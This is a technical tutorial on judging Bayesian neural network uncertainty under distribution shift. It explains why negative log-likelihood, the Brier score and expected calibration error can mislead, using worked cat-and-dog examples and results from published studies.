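$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p(y_n \mid x_n, D)$$

where $p$ is the predictive distribution and $y_n$ the true label. An input adds nothing to the sum if its true label had probability 1, and 0.69 if it had probability one half. The contribution grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Many papers flip the sign and call the result the test log-likelihood, for which higher is better.

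Uppal and colleagues take a lower NLL on OOD points as a sign that functional variance grows away from the training data. The reasoning is that a network makes more mistakes on shifted inputs, and functional variance makes those mistakes less confident. But other things also lower NLL, including several in the running example.

### The four night photographs

Each entry in the table is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the true label.

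| Photograph | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit 4.5, a cat | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Logit 3.5, a dog | 3.53 | 1.76 | 1.45 |
| Logit 2, a dog | 2.13 | 1.24 | 1.08 |
| Logit 0.5, a cat | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| **NLL** | **1.54** | **0.93** | **0.84** |

The two mislabelled dogs account for 92% of model A's total negative log-likelihood. Functional variance slightly raises the negative log-likelihood of models B and C on the cats but lowers it much more on the dogs.

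A model that ignores the photographs and always predicts a probability of one half has an NLL of ln 2, or 0.69, which is better than all three. The network's logits are worse than no information on these labels, so any change that pulls the probabilities towards one half improves the score.

### Why NLL is a proper scoring rule

Suppose 70% of people would call a blurred photograph a cat. A model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 has an expected NLL of 0.61 on this photograph. The expected NLL rises to 0.76 if the model gives 0.9, and to 0.69 if it gives 0.5. Expected NLL is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true frequency.

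Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, give the general definition. A loss is proper if the true label distribution $q$ has an expected loss at least as low as any other prediction $p$, and strictly proper if only $q$ reaches that minimum. For NLL this follows from an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[-\ln p(y)\right] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ does not depend on the model, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero only when $p$ equals $q$.

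### Accuracy, calibration and sharpness in one number

Berta and colleagues also describe how the expected NLL splits into parts:

$$\text{NLL} = \text{calibration error} + \text{uncertainty} - \text{sharpness}$$

Calibration error and sharpness depend on the actual class frequencies among inputs that receive the same prediction. Calibration error is the average divergence between those frequencies and the prediction. Sharpness is how far those frequencies lie from the class proportions in the whole dataset, so it is high for a model that sorts inputs into groups that each contain almost entirely one class. Uncertainty is the entropy of the classes in the whole dataset, which is the same for every model.

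Here are two invented classifiers for a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. Each gives one prediction for half of the inputs and a different prediction for the other half.

| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of "cat" | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.7 or 0.3 |
| Actual share of cats | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.7 or 0.3 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Calibration error | 0.04 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.69 | 0.69 |
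| Sharpness | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| **NLL** | **0.54** | **0.61** |

Classifier 1 is overconfident but has the better NLL because it separates cats from dogs better. Accuracy affects NLL mostly through sharpness.

In real networks, one part can also improve while another gets worse. Uppal and colleagues report that the MAP network had an accuracy of 79.8% and an NLL of 0.875 on ordinary CIFAR-100 test images. Their method was slightly less accurate, at 78.7%, but had a lower NLL of 0.774. An ensemble of four networks had both the lowest NLL, 0.666, and the highest accuracy, 82.7%. According to *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026), averaging several models can improve a proper score while making calibration worse. BNNs predict by averaging, so a lower NLL does not show that a BNN is better calibrated.

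Berta and colleagues propose separating the parts of the loss by fitting a temperature to the predictions and measuring the loss again. The drop estimates the calibration error, and the remaining loss estimates uncertainty minus sharpness. The estimates are rough because a single temperature cannot correct every kind of miscalibration.

### Does a lower NLL show growing functional variance?

With two classes, temperature scaling never maps two different predictions to the same value, so it changes only the calibration error. Model B is model A with a temperature of 2.22, so its entire improvement from 1.54 to 0.93 comes from better calibration. This is 87% of model C's improvement.

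Model C has the same problem if one looks only at the night photographs. Its variance is 20 on all four, which is equivalent to a temperature of 2.98, and an ordinary network with that temperature also has an NLL of 0.84 at night. Model C differs from that network in daylight. The table assumes that all four daylight photographs show cats.

| Model | NLL at night | NLL in daylight |
|---|---|---|
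| Model A | 1.54 | 0.10 |
| Model A with temperature 1.18 | 1.35 | 0.12 |
| Model B (temperature 2.22) | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Model A with temperature 2.98 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| Model C | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| Always one half | 0.69 | 0.69 |

No single temperature reproduces both of model C's NLLs. The network that matches C in daylight has an NLL of 1.35 at night, and the one that matches it at night has an NLL of 0.31 in daylight. Because the mean logits are the same here, this mismatch is evidence that C's functional variance grows under the shift.

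Changing the mean logits can lower NLL without any functional variance. If better training lowered the logits of the two dogs by 3, to 0.5 and −1, an ordinary network would have an NLL of 0.44 at night, well below model C's. Its accuracy would also rise from two in four to three in four. A reader needs the accuracy on the same shifted images to tell this improvement from an increase in variance.

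Functional variance can also make NLL worse. As with mean confidence, the ranking reverses if all four night photographs are cats. Model A's NLL is then 0.16, model B's 0.31 and model C's 0.37.

NLL also does not favour the correct variance. With the original labels, raising the night variance from 20 to 200 lowers the NLL further, from 0.84 to 0.71, and the NLL keeps falling towards 0.69 as the variance grows. If the true posterior had a variance of 20 at night, an approximation that overestimated it tenfold would score better than the true posterior.

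### What NLL estimates

*Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* explains why this happens. In that paper, Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, distinguish three distances that are easy to confuse:

- the distance from the approximate predictive distribution to the process that generated the data
- the distance from the approximate predictive distribution to the exact posterior's predictive distribution
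- the distance from the approximate posterior to the exact posterior over the weights

Up to a constant, NLL estimates only the distance to the data-generating process, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Claims about the quality of a posterior approximation concern the other two distances. NLL would be a good substitute for them if the exact posterior predicted almost perfectly, as it does with a correct model and plenty of data. But Deshpande and colleagues point out that essentially every real model is wrong in some respect, and that someone with no uncertainty left about the parameters has little reason to use Bayesian methods.

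The substitution is worse on shifted data, because the exact posterior is conditioned on daylight photographs and Bayes' rule does not guarantee that its predictions will be close to the true labels on night photographs.

The two kinds of distance coincide in some problems. *Soft information from neural-network logits and correlation-aware matching gaps* (2026) compares decoders for error-correcting codes, which infer a hidden outcome from a pattern of measurements. In that setting, "the posterior" means the true probability of the outcome given the pattern, so the difference in expected log loss between two decoders equals the difference in their average divergence from the posterior. For a BNN, "the posterior" is a distribution over weights, and this equality does not apply to it.

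### Better scores from worse posteriors

Deshpande and colleagues ran three small linear regression experiments, where they could compare every approximation with the exact posterior. They measured the error of each approximation with the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Each test set had 10,000 points.

In the first experiment, 100 training points came from a line with noise that increased with $x$. The model assumed a constant noise level that was too low everywhere. A simple Gaussian approximation was almost identical to the exact posterior, at a distance of about 0.0001. Deshpande and colleagues then multiplied its variance by factors of up to 30. This moved the approximation away from the exact posterior but raised its test log-likelihood, because the extra variance in the weights made up for the missing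 noise. The exact posterior's 95% credible interval for the slope was 0.63 to 1.07. The approximation with the highest test log-likelihood gave −0.29 to 1.99, which includes zero, so a researcher who chose it would not have concluded that $x$ has an effect.

In the second experiment, the researchers fitted a straight line to 500 points from a curve. They approximated the posterior with SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in training, instead of inflating the variances by hand. They ran SWAG with five final learning rates between 0.001 and 10. The largest gave the best test log-likelihood but the worst approximation of the posterior. Its interval for the slope was −4.46 to 0.74, while the exact posterior's was −1.96 to −1.79. Anyone who tunes SWAG's learning rate on held-out likelihood could therefore choose a poor approximation of the posterior.

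In the third experiment, ten points came from exactly the kind of line that the model assumed, with the correct noise, so a wrong model could not explain the results. Two approximations with inflated variances still scored better than the exact posterior, and their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap its interval. With so few points, the exact posterior was not centred on the true parameters, and a wider distribution put more probability near them. Inflating the variance further eventually made the score worse.

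A better NLL does not guarantee a better average prediction either. Deshpande and colleagues fitted two Gaussian processes to a noisy sine wave. One followed the wave well, with a root mean squared error of 0.355, but they had fixed its noise too high. The other predicted roughly a constant, with an error of 0.737, yet got a substantially better test log-likelihood.

### The same problem in Bayesian neural networks

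Yao, Pan and colleagues found this for BNNs five years earlier, in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (2019). They compared ten inference methods against HMC on problems small enough for HMC samples to stand in for the true posterior.

The first regression task had 80 training points from a cubic curve, with none between −1 and 1. The network had one hidden layer of 50 units. HMC's predictive uncertainty widened in the gap, while probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), which updates a simple Gaussian approximation one data point at a time, gave the same average prediction with far less uncertainty. On test points spread evenly across the whole range, including the gap, PBP's NLL was 0.25 and HMC's was 0.42. The exact posterior did worse because the network was more flexible than the data required, which left it uncertain in the gap even though the curve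 did nothing unusual there.

In a second task, Yao and colleagues chose the data so that the posterior's uncertainty was about right. The table gives the NLL of some of the methods in both tasks and the average width of their 95% prediction intervals in the first task.

| Method | Width, first task | NLL, first task | NLL, second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (reference) | 3.09 | 0.42 | 1.40 |
| Stochastic gradient HMC | 3.71 | 0.53 | 1.27 |
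| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 2.06 | 0.28 | 3.60 |
| Ensemble | 2.12 | 0.27 | 6.65 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 3.24 | 0.45 | 41.12 |
| PBP | 2.01 | 0.25 | 106.78 |

Yao and colleagues judged stochastic gradient HMC, which uses small batches of data, to be the method most similar to HMC, but it had the worst NLL of the ten methods in the first task. PBP had the best NLL in the first task and by far the worst in the second. The rankings changed because the match between model and data changed, and they conclude that such measures don't distinguish bad models from bad inference. Even in the second task, NLL was only a rough guide. One method had a better NLL than the ensemble, 5.41 against 6.65, although its prediction error was about twice as large.

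They also tested classification with training points that covered only half of each class's region and test points that covered all of it. A variational method with correlated weights had the highest accuracy, 86%, but an NLL of 2.36. HMC had an accuracy of 83% and an NLL of 0.34. Here the better posterior did have the lower NLL, because the variational method was confidently wrong in the regions the training data left out.

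Larger networks give the most direct evidence against the usual reading of NLL under shift. Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC had the best log-likelihood of the five methods they compared on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but the worst on corrupted copies. At high corruption intensities, even a single ordinary network did better. Ranking the methods by NLL on corrupted images would therefore put the one closest to the true posterior last. HMC became much more robust to noise, with a lower NLL, when they used a "cold" posterior, which is more concentrated over the weights than the Bayesian one. Their HMC chains did not explore the weight space perfectly, so they only approximate the true posterior.

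### When prediction is the aim

Deshpande and colleagues argue that test log-likelihood still suits many analyses that aim to predict new data. In these analyses the exact posterior is only one way to make predictions, and many of the arguments for using it assume that the model is correct. They also note that log-likelihood is essentially the only strictly proper score that is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the observed outcome. They ask researchers to state their goal and choose a measure that fits it. To check posterior quality, they suggest other methods, such as comparing results with long sampling runs or using simulation-based calibration, which tests an inference method on data generated from the model.

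Recent theory supports separating the two goals. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, start from the fact that the Bayes posterior minimises the average score of individual models plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the best single model. This is ideal if that model is the true one, but otherwise an average of several models may predict better.

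Suppose the data form two equal clusters around −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the model allows only one bell curve of that width. With enough data, the Bayes posterior settles on a curve centred at 0, which has an expected NLL of 3.42. Averaging the predictions of two curves, one centred at −2 and one at 2, with equal weight gives an expected NLL of 2.05.

McLatchie and colleagues instead propose a posterior that minimises the score of the averaged prediction, and they prove that it predicts at least as well as the Bayes posterior. A follow-up, *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (2026), describes the Bayes posterior as optimal when the model is correct but brittle when it is wrong. The exact Bayes posterior is therefore the wrong target for a method that aims for low test NLL, and achieving a lower NLL than the exact posterior doesn't show that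 a method approximates it well.

### Reading a curve of NLL against shift

The left end of a plot of NLL against rotation angle or corruption intensity, where there is no shift, is the easiest part to overlook. A method whose curve starts higher than the others and ends lower behaves like model B, because softer predictions raise NLL on clean images and lower it once errors become common. A method whose curve starts level with the others and rises more slowly could have the pattern of model C, or it could be more accurate under the shift.

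A plot of accuracy over the same range helps tell these apart. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Uppal and colleagues, most methods had an accuracy of about 91.5% on clean images, but their accuracy may differ on heavily blurred ones. A temperature-scaled network, with the temperature fitted on clean data, belongs in the same plot.

A horizontal line at $\ln K$ is also useful because it marks the NLL of a uniform prediction over $K$ classes, which is 2.30 for ten classes. Above that line, a method's probabilities are worse than a uniform prediction, and differences between methods mostly reflect how confident their errors are.

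Small gaps between curves are hard to interpret without error bars. Deshpande and colleagues recommend error bars of two standard errors, estimated from the spread of the individual log-probabilities. A few confident mistakes make that spread large. In their experiment with the curve, two standard errors for the exact posterior were still 0.16 with 10,000 test points. Using only a few posterior samples also biases the estimated NLL upwards.

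### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(\mathbb{1}[y_n = k] - p(y = k \mid x_n, D)\bigr)^2$$

Like NLL, the Brier score is strictly proper, but it cannot exceed 2. On the night photographs it is 0.93 for model A, 0.70 for model B, 0.63 for model C and 0.50 for the model that always predicts one half, so the models rank in the same order as they do by NLL.

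NLL and the Brier score differ most on extreme errors. If model A's logit for the first dog were 35 instead of 3.5, its NLL would rise from 1.54 to 9.40, while its Brier score would rise only from 0.93 to 0.96. Ovadia and colleagues note as drawbacks that NLL can put too much emphasis on very small probabilities and that the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events. Which score is preferable depends on how much harm a single confident error would do.

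Unlike the NLL, the Brier score is not local, which means it also depends on how the wrong classes share the remaining probability. When the true class has a probability of 0.5 and two other classes share the rest, the NLL is 0.69 however they share it, but the Brier score is 0.5 if one wrong class has all of it and 0.375 if they split it equally.

Ovadia and colleagues used the Brier score to distinguish methods that had almost the same accuracy on rotated and shifted digits. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test set but by far the best Brier score under strong shift. It also had the lowest confidence overall, so the result has the same ambiguity as model B's. Ovadia and colleagues divide the sum over classes by $K$, while others do not, so Brier scores from two papers can differ by a factor of ten on CIFAR-10.

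The Brier score splits into the same parts as NLL. Resin (2026) used this split in *Calibration in Context* to re-examine a method that sorts predictions into bins and recalibrates each class separately. On CIFAR-10, the method cut the calibration part of the score by about 85%, but the total score more than doubled and accuracy fell from 95% to 89%. A smooth, order-preserving correction improved calibration without that loss.

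### Likelihood as evidence in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use NLL to support claims about posteriors. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) reports NLL, ECE and Brier score on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and takes better values as a sign that an approximation's uncertainty remains meaningful under shift. On its regression datasets, all methods had the same NLL within the standard errors. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates the expected log-likelihood from the training data by leave-one-out cross-validation, with importance sampling to avoid refitting the network. This removes the need for a separate test set, but the estimate doesn't measure performance on shifted data.

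Some recent papers on sampling methods average in a different order, which changes the meaning of the score. *Conditional Diffusion Sampling* (2026) and *Entropic Mirror Monte Carlo* (2026) compute the NLL of each sampled network and then average the results. *Conditional Diffusion Sampling* explains that it uses NLL because no samples from the true posterior are available for comparison.

The average of the separate NLLs is never lower than the NLL of the averaged prediction, and disagreement between the networks widens the gap. For the disputed photograph from the previous section, with cat logits of −5, −5, 5 and 5, the averaged prediction has an NLL of 0.69 if the animal is a cat. The average of the four separate NLLs is 2.51. In regression with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the average over samples for one test point is

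$$\frac{(y - \bar f(x))^2 + V(x)}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

where $\bar f(x)$ is the mean of the sampled outputs. Functional variance appears here as a pure penalty. A lower value can therefore mean less functional variance, the opposite of the usual interpretation, and a reader has to check which formula a paper uses.

*SCOPE Before You Sample* (2026) has a sounder design because it compares the test NLL of its sampler with that of an HMC baseline. The median difference over eight regression benchmarks was 0.002, and the largest was 0.266. A big difference would be a reason to doubt the approximation, even if the new method scored better than HMC. A small difference is weaker evidence that the approximation is good, since very different distributions can have the same score, as model C and an ordinary network with a temperature of 2.98 do on the night photographs.

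## Expected calibration error on shifted data

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Calculating it requires correct labels, as with NLL, but a network can have a low ECE without separating the classes well.

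### From predictions to one number

The calculation has four steps:

1. For each input, take the confidence and check whether the most probable class matches the label.
2. Sort the $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, for example 15 bins of equal width between 0 and 1.
3. In each bin $B_m$, compute the accuracy and the mean confidence.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two, and average it over the bins, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions.

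$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

With a single bin, ECE is the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy. The cat-and-dog classifier classifies two of the four night photographs correctly, so the ECE is 0.866 − 0.5 = 0.366 for model A, 0.245 for model B and 0.197 for model C.

These values depend on the bins. If model A's predictions are split at a confidence of 0.75, the lower bin contains only the cat with logit 0.5. That prediction is correct and has a confidence of 0.622, so the bin's gap is 0.38. The upper bin has one correct prediction out of three and a mean confidence of 0.947, so its gap is 0.61. The weighted average of the gaps is about 0.555.

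| Bins | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bin | 0.366 | 0.245 | 0.197 |
| Two bins, split at 0.75 | 0.555 | 0.245 | 0.197 |
| Two bins of two photographs each | 0.366 | 0.245 | 0.197 |
| 15 bins of equal width | 0.555 | 0.525 | 0.516 |

On the same predictions, model C's lead over model A is 17 points with one bin, 36 points with a split at 0.75 and 4 points with 15 bins. Splitting a bin can raise ECE but never lower it, because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. In the single bin, the cat that model A labelled correctly with low confidence offsets part of model A's overconfidence about the dogs, and the split at 0.75 removes this offset. With 15 bins, almost every photograph has a bin to itself, where the accuracy can only be 0 or 1, so even a sensible confidence of 0.5 would differ from the accuracy by 0.5.

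### Too few bins and too many

ECE is meant to estimate the average gap between a model's confidence and its true probability of being correct at that confidence. Wide bins hide part of this gap because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) construct a model whose predictions run from 0.2 to 0.8, while the true probability alternates between 0.2 above and 0.2 below the prediction. The true squared calibration error is 0.04, but they prove that the binned estimate is at most 0.016 with 25 such cycles and ten bins.

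Narrow bins and small test sets have the opposite effect. The accuracy in a bin with few inputs depends partly on chance, and the absolute value counts deviations in either direction as error, so even a perfectly calibrated model has a positive ECE. For the squared version, with predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, Chatterjee and Barber put the expected value at about $M/(6N)$. A similar calculation for the ordinary version with 15 bins gives about 0.04 for 1,000 test inputs and 0.01 for 10,000. An ECE of 0.015 on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 is close to what chance alone would produce.

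No estimator removes this problem completely. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove this in *V-ECE* for a model that always predicts 0.5. If the true frequency of the class is $\theta$, the calibration error is $|\theta - 0.5|$, which has a kink at 0.5. The expected value of any estimate computed from $n$ labels is a polynomial in $\theta$, and polynomials have no kinks, so no estimator is right on average for every $\theta$.

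Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived bounds on the bias of the estimated calibration error. Their optimal number of bins grows with the cube root of the size of the test set, so a test set eight times as large should have twice as many bins.

### Low ECE from useless or opposite errors

A model that ignores its input can have a perfect ECE. If a test set has equal numbers of ten classes, a model that gives each class a probability of 0.1 has a confidence and an accuracy of 0.1. Its ECE is zero at every corruption intensity, because corrupting the images changes neither number. The model that always predicts one half has no functional variance, but its ECE on the night photographs is also zero, lower than those of models A, B and C.

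Opposite errors can also cancel. The classifier is right about all four daylight photographs, so model B is underconfident there by 0.208 and overconfident at night by 0.245. If one pools the eight photographs into one bin, its mean confidence is 0.77 and its accuracy 0.75:

| One-bin ECE | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.085 | 0.208 | 0.105 |
| Night | 0.366 | 0.245 | 0.197 |
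| Both together | 0.141 | 0.019 | 0.046 |

Model B looks almost perfectly calibrated on the pooled set but is badly calibrated on each half. Researchers should therefore compute ECE separately for each type and intensity of shift before averaging.

Overconfidence and underconfidence at the same confidence level cancel out in ECE, and finer bins don't prevent this. Suppose a network assigns a confidence of 0.8 to 100 daylight photographs and 100 night photographs, and classifies all of the daylight ones and 60 of the night ones correctly. The bin's accuracy is 0.8, so its gap is zero. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to bin by both confidence and proximity (how close an input is to other inputs). The result is never lower than ordinary ECE, but each bin holds fewer inputs, so the estimate is noisier.

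ECE also ignores how the other classes share the remaining probability. Suppose two networks label a group of animals "cat" with a confidence of 0.6, and 60% are cats while the rest are dogs. One network gives the remaining 0.4 to "dog" and the other gives it to "truck". Both have an ECE of zero for this group, although the second network's probability for "truck" should be 0.

### What the sign adds

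ECE does not show whether a network is too confident or not confident enough. Seligmann and colleagues therefore also reported a signed version, which leaves out the absolute value, so that negative values mean overconfidence. The bins then drop out of the formula, because the weighted averages add up to the overall accuracy and the overall mean confidence:

$$\text{signed ECE} = \text{accuracy} - \text{mean confidence}$$

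A badly calibrated model can have a signed ECE of zero, and model B's is close to zero. In their experiments, however, the absolute value of signed ECE was usually very close to ordinary ECE, because most models were either overconfident on nearly all predictions or underconfident on nearly all of them.

If every bin is overconfident, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, whatever the bin boundaries. In the extreme case of unseen classes, accuracy is zero, so ECE equals the mean confidence. The relation holds approximately under severe corruption, so a paper that reports accuracy and mean confidence there already gives most of the information in ECE.

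### Does low ECE show that confidence falls with accuracy?

Uppal and colleagues read low ECE at all corruption intensities as a sign that accuracy and confidence fall at a similar rate. For averages over the test set, this follows from the formula, because the gap between accuracy and mean confidence is never larger than ECE. If ECE is 0.02 at two intensities, the fall in confidence between them differs from the fall in accuracy by at most 0.04. Within a single bin, the gap is at most ECE divided by the bin's share of the predictions.

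A low ECE does not show that a network has functional variance, because any mechanism that lowers confidence can lower ECE. At night, an ordinary network with a temperature of 2.98 has the same ECE as model C, 0.197. As with NLL, the ranking would reverse if all four photographs showed cats, with an ECE of 0.134 for model A and 0.303 for model C.

David provides the clearest test on real networks. His method, tubular Laplace, samples whole networks around a path through weight space that starts at the MAP network. Averaged over all corruptions of CIFAR-100 images, ECE was 0.234 for the MAP network and 0.118 for both tubular Laplace and temperature scaling. Tubular Laplace and temperature scaling had almost the same accuracy at every severity, so the table gives only tubular Laplace's accuracy.

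| Corruption severity | Accuracy | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, tubular Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.623 | 0.057 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.084 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.480 | 0.109 | 0.108 |
| 4 | 0.412 | 0.144 | 0.148 |
| 5 | 0.315 | 0.196 | 0.209 |

The sampled posterior starts out better calibrated than a fixed temperature, but its lead shrinks as the corruption gets worse, and it ends up worse calibrated. If functional variance grew with the shift, the lead should grow instead. The differences are about as large as the variation between training runs, so they don't prove that temperature scaling is better, but there is no sign of the expected gain.

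Confidence also falls less than accuracy as corruption becomes more severe. Between severities 1 and 5, the accuracy of tubular Laplace fell by 31 points and its ECE rose by 16. If the calibration error comes from overconfidence, as is likely under corruption, mean confidence fell by only about 15 points.

A network with no posterior can achieve a very low expected calibration error (ECE). In *VOLTA*, Ray and Srivastava (2026) trained a deterministic classifier that compares each input with learned class prototypes, and then fitted a temperature. Its ECE was 0.010, compared with 0.044 to 0.102 for the baselines, which included SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout.

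ECE and the other measures can also change in opposite directions. In 2021, Fortuin and colleagues found that heavy-tailed priors gave fully connected BNNs lower test error and mostly lower NLL on MNIST, but worse calibration on rotated digits. On FashionMNIST, the same priors improved calibration but worsened OOD detection.

### The main alternatives

Equal-mass binning places the boundaries so that each bin holds the same number of predictions. Trained networks are usually very confident, so with equal-width bins most predictions fall into the top bin and the others are nearly empty. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that equal-mass bins gave consistently less biased estimates than equal-width bins on simulated data modelled on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. However, the boundaries depend on each method's confidences, so two methods on the same test set have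 different bins.

Classwise ECE checks every class probability, not only the largest one. For each class $k$, it sorts all inputs into bins $B_{m,k}$ by their probability for $k$ and compares the mean probability with the share of inputs that belong to $k$:

$$\text{classwise ECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_{m,k}|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{freq}_k(B_{m,k}) - \bar p_k(B_{m,k})\bigr|$$

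This detects the network that gives 0.4 to "truck". With 100 classes, though, the average error is tiny because nearly all the probabilities are close to zero and easy to get right. *h-calibration* (2025) notes that some researchers count only probabilities above a threshold. Canonical calibration is stricter and requires the whole vector of probabilities to match the class frequencies. According to *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025), it is harder to estimate because one has to group inputs by a vector instead of a single number.

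Debiased ECE subtracts an estimate of the part that is due to luck. For the squared error, the correction in each bin is the estimated variance of the accuracy:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\left[\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}(B_m)\,(1-\text{acc}(B_m))}{|B_m|-1}\right]$$

In a bin of 100 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.84, the squared gap is 0.0016. The correction for sampling noise is about 0.0014, so chance could explain nearly all of the squared gap. The correction is undefined for a bin with one prediction, so *h-calibration* applies it only to equal-mass bins.

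Kernel estimates replace bins with a weighted average of the outcomes of all other predictions, giving more weight to those with a similar confidence. The estimated accuracy at each confidence then depends on the width of the weighting function, much as a binned estimate depends on the number of bins. Smooth ECE applies the weighting to the differences between outcome and confidence, then integrates the absolute value of the smoothed curve from 0 to 1. It sets the width equal to the resulting error, so the width doesn't need tuning.

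The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) error needs no bins or width. With the predictions sorted by confidence, it is the largest absolute value reached by the running sum of outcome minus confidence, divided by $N$. On the night photographs, it is 0.368 for model A, 0.274 for model B and 0.242 for model C.

A newer estimator from Chatterjee and Barber also avoids bins. It sorts the predictions, multiplies the difference between outcome and prediction at each point by the same difference at the neighbouring point, and averages the products to estimate the squared calibration error. The random noise in neighbouring labels is independent, so it cancels on average, and the estimate's expected value never exceeds the true value.

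The estimator of Berta and colleagues, V-ECE, fits a correction to part of the test data and uses it on the rest only to guess whether each prediction $p_i$ is too low ($s_i = 1$) or too high ($s_i = -1$). With $y_i = 1$ for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,(y_i - p_i)$$

A wrong guess lowers the expected value, so noise in the correction cannot inflate the estimate on average. The result is also split into overconfidence and underconfidence.

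### What comparisons in 2025 and 2026 found

Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators of calibration error on 176 two-class classifiers for tabular data. To know the true error, they fitted a model of the label frequencies at each prediction and drew new labels from it. The table shows some of the results for the unsquared error. The last column is the rank correlation between the estimated and true order of eight models on the same dataset.

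| Estimator | Median of estimate ÷ truth | Share of overestimates | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 equal-width bins | 1.33 | 88% | 0.79 |
| 15 equal-mass bins | 1.21 | 75% | 0.71 |
| Smooth ECE | 1.43 | 87% | 0.78 |
| Kernel estimate | 2.20 | 97% | 0.59 |
| V-ECE | 0.84 | 27% | 0.66 |

Equal-width bins overestimate calibration error, yet they order the models as well as any other method, because the overestimate is mostly the same for all models on one dataset. For the squared error, the median ratio was 0.97 with debiasing and 2.54 without it. With more than two classes, where the estimators compare whole probability vectors, V-ECE was the most accurate and the best at ordering models. Many of the two-class classifiers were already well calibrated, and all estimators do worst on such models, so the results apply more directly to clean test sets than to corrupted images.

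Chatterjee and Barber compared their estimator with binned ones on four pretrained sentiment classifiers. Ten bins worked well for two classifiers but not for the other two, and increasing the number of bins in proportion to the test set size gave estimates that were too high at every sample size. Their estimator stayed close to the reference value on all four. In a smaller test on synthetic data, *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) found that equal-width ECE changed by up to 0.02 between 5 and 50 bins, while equal-mass and debiased versions were stable.

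David checked whether his result on clean CIFAR-100 images depended on the estimator. He used a variant of tubular Laplace that recomputes the curvature along the path, and the values are averages over three training runs.

| Method | 15 equal-width bins | 15 equal-mass bins | KS error | Classwise ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.0026 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.0019 |
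| Deep ensemble | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.0017 |
| Tubular Laplace | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.0020 |

The MAP network has the same value in the first three columns because it is overconfident in every bin, so the choice of bins doesn't change the result. Tubular Laplace is best on all three top-class measures. On the classwise measure, the deep ensemble is best and temperature scaling is slightly ahead of tubular Laplace, so David limits his claim to top-class calibration. The best values are also close to the error of about 0.01 that a perfectly calibrated model would show on 10,000 images from sampling noise, so good methods are hard to tell apart on clean data.

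Under a strong shift, calibration errors are much larger, so the choice of estimator matters less. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports an ECE of 61.9% for an uncalibrated LeNet on SVHN digits and 21.5% after a correction designed for covariate shift. An estimation error of one or two points would not change that comparison.

### Which variant to report

The most useful main metric is top-class ECE with 15 equal-width bins, computed separately for each corruption and severity on the full test set. This setting is common, so readers can compare the results with other papers, and it ranked models well in the benchmark by Berta and colleagues. Accuracy minus mean confidence is worth reporting alongside it, since it shows whether a model is over- or underconfident on average and needs no bins.

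Equal-mass ECE with 15 bins is a quick check on equal-width ECE. If the two rank the methods differently, the difference between the methods is too small to support a claim about which is better calibrated. Classwise ECE is worth adding if the user needs the probabilities of classes other than the predicted one. With fewer than a few thousand labelled images, the debiased squared calibration error on equal-mass bins or V-ECE is safer than the ordinary ECE formula.

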